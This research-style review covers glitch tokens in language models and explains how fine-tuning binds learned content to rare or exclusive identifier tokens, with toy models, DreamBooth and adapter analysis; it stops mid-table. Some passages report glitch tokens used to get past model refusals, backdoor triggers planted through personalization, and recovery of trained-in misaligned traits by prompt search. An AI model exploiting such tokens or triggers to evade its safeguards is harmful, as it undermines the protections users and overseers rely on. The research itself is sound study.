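Bitcoin and the game do not explain the tyrants and the despair. Watkins argued that mathematics might explain why the token caused erratic behaviour, but not why it caused this kind. Selection explains part of it, because Watkins had tried well over a hundred tokens with a dozen phrasings and followed up the most striking result. The same "immediately" prompt produced nothing noteworthy with the other tokens. The gloomy theme persisted over many samples, so it was a stable feature of davinci-instruct-beta, but text-davinci-003's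 poems were mostly about courage, wisdom and beauty. If the gloom had come from what people wrote about Peter Todd, it should have appeared in both models, assuming similar training data. It seems more likely that " petertodd" held a little content about cryptocurrency and that the models made up the rest.

On 14 February 2023, ChatGPT stopped failing on these tokens, and its poems about " petertodd" became dull verses in praise of a Bitcoin developer. Watkins thought the string was probably now being split into the tokens " pet", "erto" and "dd". If so, ChatGPT had already learned about Peter Todd, but mostly from other spellings of his name. Watkins first took the change for a deliberate patch, but doubted this later in *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024). A switch to a different vocabulary would have had the same effect.

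### Glitch tokens as evidence of training data

Newer models with new vocabularies also have glitch tokens. In 2025, GPT-5 failed to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" and returned a Malayalam word that means "people". A model with no information about the token would be unlikely to produce a near-synonym, so GPT-5 had apparently learned roughly what the word meant, but not its spelling or language. This is only one example, but it fits a weakly trained embedding better than an untrained one.

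If such traces exist, they can reveal something about a company's unpublished training data. When a whole Chinese phrase is a single token, a model can't work out its meaning from the characters, so a correct translation means training linked that token to its meaning.

A test published in September 2025 applied this reasoning to the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows in gpt-oss. The tester asked five OpenAI models to translate each token and name its language, giving each model four attempts per token. Claude 4, used as a control, always answered correctly, so the phrases themselves are not difficult. The published results cover 49 tokens. GPT-5 was right on all four attempts for 18 of them and on none for 19. All five models failed every attempt on 11 tokens, including the "colour entertainment lottery" phrase mentioned earlier.

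Repeated correct answers are good evidence that a token occurred in training, but they don't show where the training data came from. One possible source is GitHub, a code-sharing site where some projects are spam and others contain lists of phrases to block. The number of GitHub search results for a phrase had a rank correlation of 0.448 with the number of correct answers. This correlation is statistically significant but accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking (0.448² ≈ 0.20). Phrases that are common on GitHub are probably common elsewhere on the web too, so the correlation can't show that OpenAI took them from GitHub.

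Wrong answers are much weaker evidence, because a model can evidently fail on a token that it has seen. The unrecognized tokens' long rows suggest that they were in the training data, although the tester concluded that they probably weren't. The smaller gpt-oss model also translated a few phrases that GPT-5 never got right, each at least twice.

### Effects on ordinary tasks and on safety

Glitch tokens turn up in product names and code as well as in strings most users will never type, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome". When asked about it, a model described a game about building forts, but when the name was written as "fort awesome", the model correctly described a library of icons.

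To measure how common such failures are, Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models. For each token, the model had to answer a question about something whose name contained the token, copy a sentence that included it, and complete code that used it as a name. The models failed at least one of these three tasks for 70.7% of the tokens.

The study behind that figure counts a token as a glitch token if the model can't repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Depending on the model, 15% to 29% of the tokens on the list failed only the counting test, and many of those are probably well trained. The researchers also didn't try the same tasks with normal tokens, so some of the failures may have occurred because the tasks are hard.

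Feeding the model the same text encoded as different tokens better measures the effect of the tokens themselves. When the researchers did this for every token with a suitable replacement, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, so the original tokens caused a substantial part of the failures.

Glitch tokens matter much less on standard benchmarks. Only 1.9% of the questions in four benchmarks contained one, though the share was 7.6% in HumanEval, a programming test. Replacing the tokens changed the result for 7 of 489 questions. A model can usually answer correctly despite a glitch token, unless the answer depends on that token.

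Glitch tokens may also weaken a model's refusals. *GlitchPatch* inserted randomly chosen glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests, ranging from 17.3% for Llama-3.1-70B to 30.9% for Mistral-7B. The researchers didn't test the requests without glitch tokens, so it is unclear how often the models would have answered anyway. But when they encoded the same text with other tokens where possible, the rate fell to 6.1%, which suggests that the glitch tokens caused most of the unsafe answers. Another model graded the answers and agreed with human annotators on 93% of a sample, so small differences mean little, but a drop of 17 percentage points is too large to dismiss as grading error.

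*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by much of the same team, reports a far higher average unsafe rate of 96.36%, which fell to 2.87% after the team edited the tokens' embeddings. The researchers also found that the effect carried over to other model families and to commercial systems, and they notified nine providers. The *GlitchPatch* experiment followed the earlier study's approach but drew its tokens uniformly from its full list, so its 23.4% is the better estimate for an arbitrary glitch token. The 96% figure may be closer to what an attacker could achieve with well-chosen tokens. Neither result explains why the refusals fail. The model may misread the request, or the token may make the input unlike the examples from which the model learned to refuse.

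### Odd output from ordinary text

Common words can also trigger strange answers. In July 2026, users found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 responded oddly to the words "see the below" followed by a dash on a new line. It often wrote something that looked like another user's message, such as a personal question or a chat transcript, instead of asking what it was supposed to see. Hruss (2026), in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, first suspected a leak of other people's prompts, but then concluded that the model was continuing what looked like an unfinished prompt. When asked about the text afterwards, Claude consistently attributed it to the user. The effect was unreliable. One reader got it about 70% of the time with a variant of the message, while another failed more than 30 times on Claude's website but succeeded through Anthropic's API.

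*GlitchPatch* cites Hruss's post as a case of glitch tokens in Claude Opus 5. The study defines glitch tokens by the behaviour they cause, so the citation is understandable, but everything in the message is common in ordinary text.

Measurements of a closely related effect also point to unfinished text. *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) reports 649 calls to Opus 5 through Amazon's service and 720 through Anthropic's. When sent three hyphens, which mark a dividing line in Markdown (a simple formatting language), the model often wrote a whole story or essay, and its replies averaged 1,326 tokens. When sent two hyphens, which have no such meaning, it replied briefly that the message looked empty.

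The model also continued text from the point where the text broke off. After a file header that ended in the word "post", replies began with "_id" or "_title", as if to complete "post_id" or "post_title". When an ordinary sentence broke off in the middle of a word, Opus 5 replied in all 12 trials that the message seemed cut off.

Without background instructions, Opus 5 responded to three hyphens by writing a document in 7 to 10 of 12 trials. When the instructions explained that it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it wrote no documents in 24 trials and asked for clarification each time. These instructions don't change a token's row, so if the row had been the problem, the model should still have struggled to read the message. Opus 5 could read the hyphens, but without the instructions it often treated them as part of a document to continue.

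## Why does fine-tuning attach the easiest pattern to a rare token?

Suppose someone fine-tunes an image model on five photographs of a dog, all taken with the same cheap camera, and captions each one "a photo of sks dog". The trainer wants the identifier "sks" to mean this dog, but the photographs also share a grainy texture, and the model may learn that "sks" means grain. Two toy calculations show how this can happen, one about which word in the caption takes on the new content and the other about which part of that content the model learns first.

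### Which word gets the credit?

Let the model's output be a single number, the amount of new content in the picture. The word "dog" contributes c and the identifier "sks" contributes v, so the output is c + v for "sks dog" and c for "dog" alone. The target is 1 for the new photographs, captioned "sks dog", and 0 for ordinary pictures of dogs, captioned "dog". The loss for each example is half the squared difference between output and target.

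Both contributions start at zero. If the trainer uses only the new photographs, raising c and raising v have the same effect on the output, so each step of gradient descent changes them equally:

c ← c + η(1 − c − v)

v ← v + η(1 − c − v)

They stop at 0.5 each. The output for "sks dog" is then exactly right, but half of the new content also appears when someone asks for any dog.

If each step also includes an ordinary picture, c gets an extra correction of −ηc. The rule for v stays the same, because the identifier is not in the ordinary caption. Now only c = 0 and v = 1 fit both kinds of example. With a step size of 0.1, training proceeds like this:

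| Steps | New photographs only: c and v | With ordinary pictures: c | With ordinary pictures: v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 each | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.49 each | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.50 each | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.50 each | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The identifier becomes associated with whatever the new examples share and the ordinary ones lack. The training equations don't distinguish the dog's face from the image grain, the lighting or the sofa in the background.

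*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), a method for personalizing image models, deliberately adds ordinary examples to the training data. Before fine-tuning, the model generates about 1,000 pictures for a plain caption such as "a dog", then trains on them together with three to five photographs of the subject. Without the generated pictures, other members of the class came to resemble the subject more, with an average similarity of 0.664 instead of 0.493. In the toy model, this corresponds to new content leaking into c. As a side effect, the model learns to associate the camera's grain with the identifier rather than with "dog", because the generated pictures don't have that grain.

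The equal split depends on the two words being equally prominent in the model's internal representation. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, work out a more general version for language models, using ridge regression, a form of regression that penalizes large coefficients. In slightly different notation, the share of the new behaviour that the model assigns to the trigger is

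L = 1 / (1 + b/n + b/(a + qm))

n is the number of new examples and m the number of ordinary ones. The similarity q ranges from 0, if the ordinary examples are unrelated to the new ones, to 1, if they differ only in lacking the trigger and the behaviour. The constant a measures how strongly the penalty discourages assigning the behaviour to the shared task, and b how strongly it discourages assigning it to the trigger. Both are expressed as numbers of examples. Clarke and colleagues assume that b is much larger than a, because a name is a small part of a prompt.

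With the illustrative values a = 50 and b = 1,500, 5,000 new examples alone give the trigger a share of 3%. Adding 5,000 well-matched ordinary examples raises it to 63%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. The number of new examples caps the share at 77%, however much ordinary data is added. If the ordinary data is unrelated (q = 0), the share stays at 3%.

The researchers also looked for this reassignment inside a model. They fine-tuned a language model on number lists written by a copy instructed to answer in German, with the name "Michael" as the trigger. They measured how far ordinary chat prompts moved the model's internal state in the direction that a request for German normally moves it. After training on those lists alone, the shift was 100 for prompts with "Michael" and 51 for other prompts. After training on a twentieth of those lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones, it was 600 with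 "Michael" and about 29 without. This matches the toy model's prediction, but the measurements come from only two training runs.

The regression wrongly predicts that new examples alone will never have much effect, since 50,000 of them were enough for another model. It also leaves out the optimizer. In one setting, the model answered "Michael" in German at least 88% of the time when trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, and never when trained with plain SGD, though the SGD runs may have been too short.

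The toy model uses the update rule that Rescorla and Wagner proposed in 1972 for animal conditioning. If a bell and a light always precede food together, an animal's expectation of food divides between them, and ringing the bell without food shifts the expectation to the light.

### Which pattern does the model learn first?

Now suppose the identifier has the new content to itself, and that this content consists of two patterns, the grain and the dog. Each has a strength s, which measures how steeply the loss falls as the model learns that pattern. With a step size of η, every step of gradient descent closes a fraction ηs of the remaining gap, so after n steps the model has learned

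1 − (1 − ηs)ⁿ

of the pattern. With η = 0.1, the result for a pattern of strength 1 and one of strength 0.05 is:

| Steps | Strength 1 | Strength 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 10% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 39% |
| 420 | Over 99.9% | 88% |

If training stops after 20 steps, the identifier mostly represents the strong pattern, because the weak pattern takes 21 times as many steps to learn to the same degree.

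Some people add faint, specially computed noise to their photographs so that nobody can train a usable model on them. In *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose that a model fine-tuned on these photographs attaches the noise to the identifier because learning the noise is an easier way to reduce the loss than learning the person's face.

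The calculation assumes plain gradient descent. In the toy model, where each pattern has its own coefficient, Adam would remove most of the strong pattern's head start because it rescales each weight separately. In a real network, each weight contributes to many patterns, so the strong pattern dominates each weight's gradient and rescaling doesn't separate it from the weaker ones. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the head start remains.

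### Shortcut learning and simplicity bias

A shortcut is a pattern that lowers the training loss quickly but isn't what the trainer wanted the model to learn. One common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on simple patterns even when more complex ones are just as useful.

The bias can be extreme. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network with one hidden layer that could classify its inputs perfectly using either one simple feature or any of 249 complex ones. Scrambling the complex features did not affect its performance, but scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), networks preferred colour to orientation when both predicted the label equally well. The researchers argue that many more settings of a network's weights correspond to simple rules than to complex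 ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple rule.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains how learning one feature early can permanently keep a network from learning others. Once the network classifies an example correctly using one feature, that example's loss and gradient are small, so little signal remains for learning anything else. In a simple two-dimensional task, training for longer, adding weight decay and switching to Adam did not make the network use the neglected feature.

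These experiments are about classifiers, and their results don't transfer directly to the dog and the grain. A classifier's input contains several cues that predict one label, so the cues compete. In the toy model, if two cues of strength 1 and 0.05 predict the same target, the stronger one gets 95% of the credit, and further training doesn't change that. An image model has to produce both the dog and the grain. Learning the grain doesn't reduce the error from a missing dog, so the gradient for the dog remains. Gradient starvation therefore better describes how the words "dog" and "sks" compete for the same content than how the dog and the grain compete. An adapter too small to store both patterns would be an exception, because learning one would leave less room for the other.

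Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression, which gives another reason to expect trouble from small datasets. The best model minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe both the model and the errors it leaves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and leaves half a bit of error per example, while the intended pattern takes 1,000 bits and leaves a tenth of a bit. The intended pattern gives a smaller total only after about 2,500 examples. A person personalizing an image model has perhaps five, although after pretraining a dog takes far fewer bits to describe than it would from scratch. However, Marty and colleagues also identify conditions in which limiting the data protects a model from learning complex but unreliable cues.

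It is also hard to predict which pattern will be easy to learn. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe the noise as high-frequency, meaning that it varies over very short distances, and as easier to learn than a face. But *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that image classifiers favour a few low-frequency patterns over many high-frequency ones, even where the high-frequency ones predict the label better. So the noise can't be easy to learn just because it is fine-grained. Liu, Chen and colleagues also note that random noise of the same strength does not harm personalization. The computed noise probably works because it is designed to have a large effect inside the model, even if it looks faint to a person.

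A network's design also affects which patterns are easy to learn. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes an experiment with pairs of image tiles in which either tile was enough to predict the label. Networks with the standard activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input, were prone to shortcuts. Training the activation function itself could steer networks towards either tile, so gradient descent alone doesn't determine which tile a network relies on.

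### Exclusivity or rarity?

The toy model does not represent how rare the identifier was in pretraining. Only exclusivity matters, so a common word could work as well. The trigger in the number-list experiment was "Michael", a common English name, and with enough ordinary lists the model answered in German on 72% of prompts containing the name and on none of the others.

Limiting a token to examples that show a pattern has no effect unless the training data also includes ordinary examples without the token. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on computer code with hidden security flaws, which tends to make a model behave badly on unrelated topics too. In the first version, 6,000 flawed examples contained a meaningless marker string and 6,000 sound examples did not. The model then misbehaved only when the marker was present. In the second version,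 all the training examples were flawed and contained the marker, and the model misbehaved with or without it. The toy model predicts the same contrast, with v close to 1 in the first version and the credit divided in the second.

However, a different kind of prompt did confine the behaviour without any contrasting examples. When Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every flawed example, the model behaved much better once they removed the sentence. The toy model can accommodate this if v starts above zero. Suppose the sentence already produces most of the behaviour, so that v starts at 0.9. The remaining error is only 0.1, and training on the new examples alone divides it equally, leaving c at 0.05 instead of 0.5. Tan and colleagues give much the same explanation, that a prompt which makes the behaviour less surprising leaves less pressure on the model to change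 in general.

They also tested directly whether existing meaning matters, by training a smaller model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". After this training, but not before it, prompts that used one of these associations could keep the matching behaviour from spreading to other prompts.

A word can also start with a meaning that conflicts with the new content. If v starts at −0.5, training on the new examples alone ends with c at 0.75 and v at only 0.25. If training also includes ordinary examples, c still ends at 0 and v at 1, but after 20 steps v has reached 0.50 instead of 0.67. A token without a strong meaning avoids this delay, which is why Ruiz and colleagues recommend rare tokens. In their experience, words such as "unique" and "special" worked less well because the model first had to separate them from their usual meaning. Random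 strings such as "xxy5syt00" had a similar problem, since the tokenizer may split them into single letters that the model knows well. They don't report measurements for either observation.

There is some evidence of the advantage in language models. In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained models to give a fixed response to a secret string, as a mark of ownership. They succeeded in all four models with under-trained tokens but in only two with randomly chosen ones. They made one such string per model, so the comparison is small.

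Rarity also helps preserve the learned pattern after fine-tuning. Suppose someone trains the finished model on new data in which the identifier appears on its own with a target of 0. With a step size of 0.1, each appearance removes a tenth of v, so 20 appearances reduce it from 1 to 0.12. Further training would soon correct a common word in this way, but a token that hardly anyone writes would appear too seldom to be corrected, unless changes to other weights happened to affect it.

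Rare tokens may also influence the rest of the text more strongly. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, blocked one token at a time from influencing the others and measured how much the others' representations changed. Rare tokens generally had more influence than frequent ones. In the toy model, a more prominent identifier would take a larger share of the credit even without ordinary examples. But the rare tokens in that study were words that the models had learned, rather than under-trained tokens. The most extreme influence also disappeared when the researchers randomly replaced 10% of the input tokens during training, so it may have been a by-product of overfitting.

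### Objections about the length of training

In the toy model, longer training makes the dog more recognizable but doesn't make the picture cleaner, because the model learns the dog without unlearning the grain, which is the easier pattern. After 420 steps, the identifier carries 88% of the dog and nearly all of the grain.

Ruiz and colleagues, who usually stop training after about 1,000 steps, also found that models trained for too long tended to reproduce the poses and viewpoints of the original photographs. In terms of the toy model, the identifier had become associated with even more of what the photographs had in common.

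For patterns that do compete, theory gives little reason to expect training to convergence to help. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* (2023) points out that simplicity bias describes only the early part of training and doesn't explain why a network fails to learn a better feature later. It attributes this failure to the usual classification loss, which favours solutions that separate the classes by the widest possible margin. These solutions can depend on a shortcut even when a perfectly reliable feature is available. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that, for a class of small networks, the bias can become extreme as the loss approaches zero. It suggests, only as a hypothesis, that networks trained to a very small loss may be harder to fine-tune for new tasks.

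An identifier that is rare in pretraining isn't rare during fine-tuning. It appears in every caption of the subject, so its embedding row gets a gradient at nearly every step. The effects of long gaps between appearances, such as Adam's outsized first step after a gap, therefore don't carry over. Fine-tuning normally starts with fresh running averages, and Adam's correction for the start of training then makes the first step about one learning rate for any token, rare or not. Rarity in pretraining determines only where the identifier's embedding starts and how often later data will contain the identifier.

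### Where does the content sit?

A token can become a carrier without any change to its own row. What changes depends on which weights the trainer allows to change.

Textual inversion, another way to personalize an image model, freezes the whole model and trains only the embedding row of a new token. That row holds all the new content, but it can only select from what the frozen model can already draw. Ruiz and colleagues compared textual inversion with their own method, DreamBooth, using the same image model. Pictures from textual inversion had an average similarity to the real subject of 0.569, compared with 0.668 for DreamBooth. Different real photographs of the same subject scored 0.774.

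*In other weights.* Many people instead train an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the embedding rows alone. The most common type is LoRA, which adds an update ΔW to some of the model's weight matrices. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *TokenScanner*, show why such an update comes to respond to one token. Let hᵢ be the vector that represents the trigger in training example i, and δᵢ the gradient of the loss at the output of the layer. The example's gradient with respect to ΔW is δᵢhᵢᵀ. If the trigger's vector is nearly the same in every example, with an average of h̄, these updates add up to

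ΔW ≈ −η (Σᵢ δᵢ) h̄ᵀ

When the input later contains a token with vector h, the adapter adds

ΔWh ≈ −η (Σᵢ δᵢ)(h̄ · h)

to the layer's output. The sum of the δᵢ holds the content, and the product h̄ · h determines how much of it appears. The trigger's row works like an address. More training examples with the trigger make the sum larger, and Liu and Zhang found that the trigger generally stood out more from the rest of the vocabulary as its share of the training prompts grew.

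The formula also predicts that tokens with similar vectors will evoke the same content. Liu and Zhang observed this in backdoored image models. When the trigger is "fashion", for example, the model may also respond to "fashionable". For one unusual trigger, "pass=9071", the heightened response spread to more than 900 neighbouring tokens.

The derivation is a rough approximation that ignores Adam and the low-rank form of the update. It applies to every word in the caption, not just the trigger. If "photo" and "dog" appear in the same captions, they leave similar traces in ΔW, and only ordinary examples can cancel those traces. Credit is assigned the same way whether the contributions c and v are in the rows or in an adapter.

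Under-trained tokens could be a special case because their embedding rows can be almost identical, as in GPT-J. If someone trained an adapter to respond to one of these tokens while keeping the rows frozen, the others would probably trigger the same content, though the extent of the overlap would have to be measured.

Full fine-tuning changes both the embedding rows and all the other weights, but not necessarily by comparable amounts. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained the text encoder (the part that processes the caption) and the image network together for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0000005. If each step changes a number by about the learning rate, each number in the identifier's row could move by about 0.0005 in total. If a typical entry is around 0.02, that is a change of 2.5%. Unless the model is extremely sensitive to small changes in that row, most of the new content must have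 been in the other weights, where many small changes can add up.

In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) separated the two kinds of storage in a language model. They added a new token and trained only its input and output rows until the token stood for a bad trait, such as giving reckless advice about extreme sports. They then froze those rows and trained an adapter on reckless answers, using the token as the entire system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), and included clean examples for contrast. Afterward, they removed the token's rows and kept the adapter.

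Removing the rows made the trait hard to elicit but didn't delete it. In one of three models, asking in plain English for dangerous sports advice led to misaligned answers on other topics 0.1% of the time, compared with 32% when the researchers had used an English sentence instead of the new token. But in the other two models, they recovered much of the trait by using full access to the weights to search for effective prompts. So the content was in the adapter, and the token's row had been one way to elicit it.

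The position of a token's row still appears to determine which other inputs can trigger content stored elsewhere. In a control experiment, the new token kept its initial row, a copy of the row for "thing", and users could bring the trait back by typing something that looked like the token. This rarely worked when the row had been trained.

Behaviour tied to a rare token often appears without it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a "quarantine" token that was supposed to confine unsafe behaviour to prompts that contained it. The behaviour often still appeared when prompts replaced the token with English synonyms or stated that the model was not in quarantine, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

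### Predictions

The account makes several predictions that experiments can check:

| Prediction | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity matters more than rarity | Use a rare token and a common word equally exclusively, with the same ordinary examples | The common word fails to take on the content even with longer training |
| Ordinary examples keep new content out of shared words | Remove them, or add the identifier to their captions | The content stays just as specific to the identifier |
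| The easy pattern comes first | Save the model at intervals and measure each pattern separately | The intended subject appears first |
| Longer training adds the subject but doesn't remove the easy pattern | Train far beyond the usual stopping point | The unwanted pattern fades without any change to the data |
| Later use of the identifier in ordinary contexts weakens it | Continue training with and without such examples | Both versions keep the content equally well |

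One possible remedy is to give the unwanted pattern its own token. If the captions read "sks dog with zxq", and "zxq" never appears without "sks", the toy model predicts that the two tokens will split the grain, as "dog" and "sks" do when there are no ordinary examples, leaving the identifier with about half. The extra token should take more if its existing meaning already fits the pattern, or if some training pictures have the grain but not the dog.

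To find out where the content is stored, researchers can swap the token's row between the original and fine-tuned models. If the original model produces the content with the trained row, the row is enough to store it. If the fine-tuned model still produces the content with the original row, the other weights are enough. If neither combination produces it, the content depends on both changes.

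## What do identifiers in personalized image models absorb besides the subject?

Personalized image models make this account easy to check, because anyone can prompt one with the identifier and look at the resulting image. Unwanted content can come from the fine-tuning photographs, or the token may have carried it beforehand.

### DreamBooth and textual inversion

Most personalization research uses diffusion models. To train one, developers add random static to captioned pictures and have the model predict the static. The finished model can then start from pure static and remove it step by step until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the caption into vectors that guide each prediction. If s is the static and ŝ the model's prediction, the loss is

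‖s − ŝ‖²

added up over the whole picture. Nothing in this formula singles out the subject, so an error in the wallpaper counts as much as an equally large error in the dog.

In DreamBooth, Ruiz and colleagues caption every photograph "a [identifier] [class noun]", as in "a sks dog". The class noun lets the model build on what it has already learned about dogs. In a test with five subjects, the average similarity to the real subject was 0.744 with the right noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. Calling a backpack a "can" sometimes produced cylindrical backpacks.

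The ordinary pictures that the model generates for itself before fine-tuning enter the loss as a second term, called prior preservation:

loss(photographs, "a sks dog") + λ × loss(generated pictures, "a dog")

The weight λ is normally 1. Prior preservation keeps new content out of "dog", but it can also make pictures less like the subject. When Ruiz and colleagues added the second term in a comparison on 15 subjects, similarity to the subject fell from 0.712 to 0.684, although the pictures became slightly more varied. In *Direct Consistency Optimization for Robust Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2024) likewise found that prior preservation makes the model follow prompts better but reduces likeness. In *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models*, Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2024) noticed that it could also make pictures of ordinary cats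 blurrier and less realistic. This may be because the model is learning from its own output, including its flaws.

Ruiz and colleagues chose rare identifiers for Imagen, Google's image model, by randomly drawing tokens of at most three characters from positions 5,000 to 10,000 in the text encoder's vocabulary. The vocabulary has about 32,000 entries, ordered roughly by frequency, so these tokens are uncommon but far from the rarest, and most are probably not under-trained. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack* (2023) describes how personalization can also plant a backdoor.

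Textual inversion doesn't need a rare token because it adds a new one and trains only that token's embedding row. The row usually starts as a copy of the row for the class noun, such as "dog", and training takes 3,000 to 5,000 steps. Ruiz and colleagues had 72 people compare pictures from DreamBooth and textual inversion. The participants preferred DreamBooth for likeness to the subject in 68% of comparisons, preferred textual inversion in 22%, and were undecided in the rest.

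Later methods often combine learning an embedding for a new token with fine-tuning the image network. Zeng and colleagues train the embedding for about 100 steps, just enough for a rough likeness, then freeze it and fine-tune the network. A Hugging Face training script adds new tokens for each subject and, by default, trains their embeddings for the first half of the run.

### The trouble with "sks"

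Ruiz and colleagues did not release their code, so users relied on other people's versions. According to Zeng and colleagues, the earliest public version used "sks" as the identifier, and Hugging Face's widely used code kept it. A tutorial from Keras, a deep-learning library, still uses "sks" with Stable Diffusion 3, a much later model.

The identifier "sks" is also the name of a rifle. In the forum post *is sks the optimal initializer?*, nlatina reported that guns appeared at random in pictures from personalized models, though someone replied that they had not had this problem. Lee and colleagues also found guns in their DreamBooth results, surrounding a dog in one picture and held by a toy monster in another. They concluded that "sks" carried unwanted meaning and stopped using rare identifiers altogether. Instead, they write captions in ordinary language and train a copy of the class noun's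 embedding.

The photographs of the dog presumably contained no guns, so the guns must have come from pretraining. Fine-tuning would discourage guns in the photographed scenes, but a handful of photographs cover very few scenes, so the identifier's old meaning could resurface in a new setting. This explanation is plausible but untested. The evidence for the effect consists of two pictures and some users' reports, and nobody in these accounts counted how often the guns appeared.

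Still, one clear case is enough to show that a rare token can have a meaning of its own. An even rarer token might help. *A Data Perspective* (He et al., 2025) uses "olis" because it was the least used token in its model's vocabulary. But even an unused token would affect the output, because the model responds to any embedding it receives. If the subject is a dog, starting from the embedding for "dog" at least gives the identifier a meaning that suits it.

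### Backgrounds, poses and styles

The photographs themselves are a larger source of unwanted content. Kim, Park and Rhee (2024), in *Selectively Informative Description can Reduce Undesired Embedding Entanglements in Text-to-Image Personalization*, sorted what they found into five kinds:

| Kind | What the identifier picks up |
|---|---|
| Background | The room or landscape behind the subject |
| Nearby object | Something beside it, such as a potted plant |
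| Tied object | Something attached to or inside it, such as blueberries in a bowl |
| Substance | The things depicted, when the user wanted only the style |
| Pose | The subject's position, especially if there is only one photograph |

Attention maps show which parts of a picture each word in the prompt influences most. After ordinary DreamBooth training, the identifier's map often covered unwanted objects as well as the subject. This was rare when the training photographs showed the subject from many angles with little else in view. It also happened with textual inversion, so it does not depend on whether the learned content is stored in the token's embedding or in other weights.

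Captions that name the other things in the picture reduce the problem. Kim, Park and Rhee compared four levels of detail, starting with a caption that gave only the identifier and class noun. Naming the unwanted objects improved the results considerably, and describing them in detail often helped further. The fourth level also described the subject, which made the results worse because the descriptive words absorbed details that the identifier should have learned. Lee and colleagues found a similar benefit from fuller captions with a dog photographed on a couch. When the prompt asked for a lake, the model trained with short captions still put the dog on a couch, while the one trained with full captions followed the prompt.

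The toy model predicts this, because if the word "couch" already produces most of the couch, little error remains for the identifier to correct. The fourth level shows that the same rule applies to the content the trainer wants. Both sets of researchers made these comparisons mainly by showing example pictures, so the comparisons establish the direction of the effect better than its size.

Another approach is to give the unwanted content its own tokens. *ConceptPrism* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) trains one "target" token for the subject and a set of "residual" tokens for each photograph. One loss trains the target token and each photograph's residual tokens to reproduce that photograph together. A second loss penalizes residual tokens that affect the model's predictions for the other photographs, which pushes everything the photographs share into the target token.

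Adding residual tokens raised the score for following prompts from 0.345 to 0.358, but similarity to the subject fell from 0.197 to 0.183, apparently because the residual tokens had absorbed part of the subject. Adding the second loss raised similarity to 0.207. These similarity scores aren't comparable with those of Ruiz and colleagues, which use a different measure. The differences are small, but the pictures support the same interpretation. When prompted with a residual token alone, the model drew backgrounds and lighting like those of the matching photograph, without the subject.

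*ConceptPrism* also demonstrates the role of exclusivity with photographs of a dog. When every photograph had an orange background, the target token absorbed the orange. Adding one photograph with a different background prevented this.

Fine texture can enter an identifier in the same way. *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance* (2025) describes attempts to improve DreamBooth portraits by editing the training photographs. When the researchers enlarged the photographs with an AI upscaler, the texture it added appeared in the generated pictures. When they cut out the background imperfectly, the model learned the smudged edge around the hair as part of the person. When they put a geometric pattern behind the subject, the model learned the pattern more than the subject. They deliberately overfit the model, which probably strengthened all three effects. Nobody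 had designed the upscaler's texture to interfere with training, so it closely parallels the camera grain in the toy example.

Absorbed content can improve a model's test scores. The usual measure of likeness compares whole pictures, so a model scores higher if it copies the sofa along with the dog. Kim, Park and Rhee found that background copying strongly affects this measure, so they devised separate scores for the subject and its surroundings. DreamBooth may therefore score higher than textual inversion on likeness partly because it copies more of the original photographs, although the people who compared the pictures also preferred DreamBooth.

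### Photographs altered to resist copying

A caption can name a couch, but some patterns have no ordinary name. The most thoroughly studied example is the computed noise that people add to protect their photographs. These protections choose a small change δ for each photograph x that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximize loss(x + δ), with no pixel changing by more than r

Liu, Chen and colleagues mostly used r = 11 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, a change of about 4%. The more elaborate methods also simulate the copier by repeatedly fine-tuning a stand-in model on the altered photographs, then updating the noise to raise that model's loss.

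A noise pattern chosen to raise the loss can also be easy to learn, because it leaves a large error for fine-tuning to remove. If the noise is similar enough across the photographs, removing that error is the fastest way to lower the loss.

Liu and colleagues selected eight photographs of each of four people from a face dataset. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DreamBooth on half of the photographs, using "sks person" as the caption's subject, and kept the rest for comparison. They then generated 32 pictures of each person. The identity score is the similarity between generated and real faces according to two face-recognition programs. The quality score averages two automatic ratings of picture quality. Both scores range from −1 to 1.

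| Protection | How it computes the noise | Identity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.13 | 0.15 |
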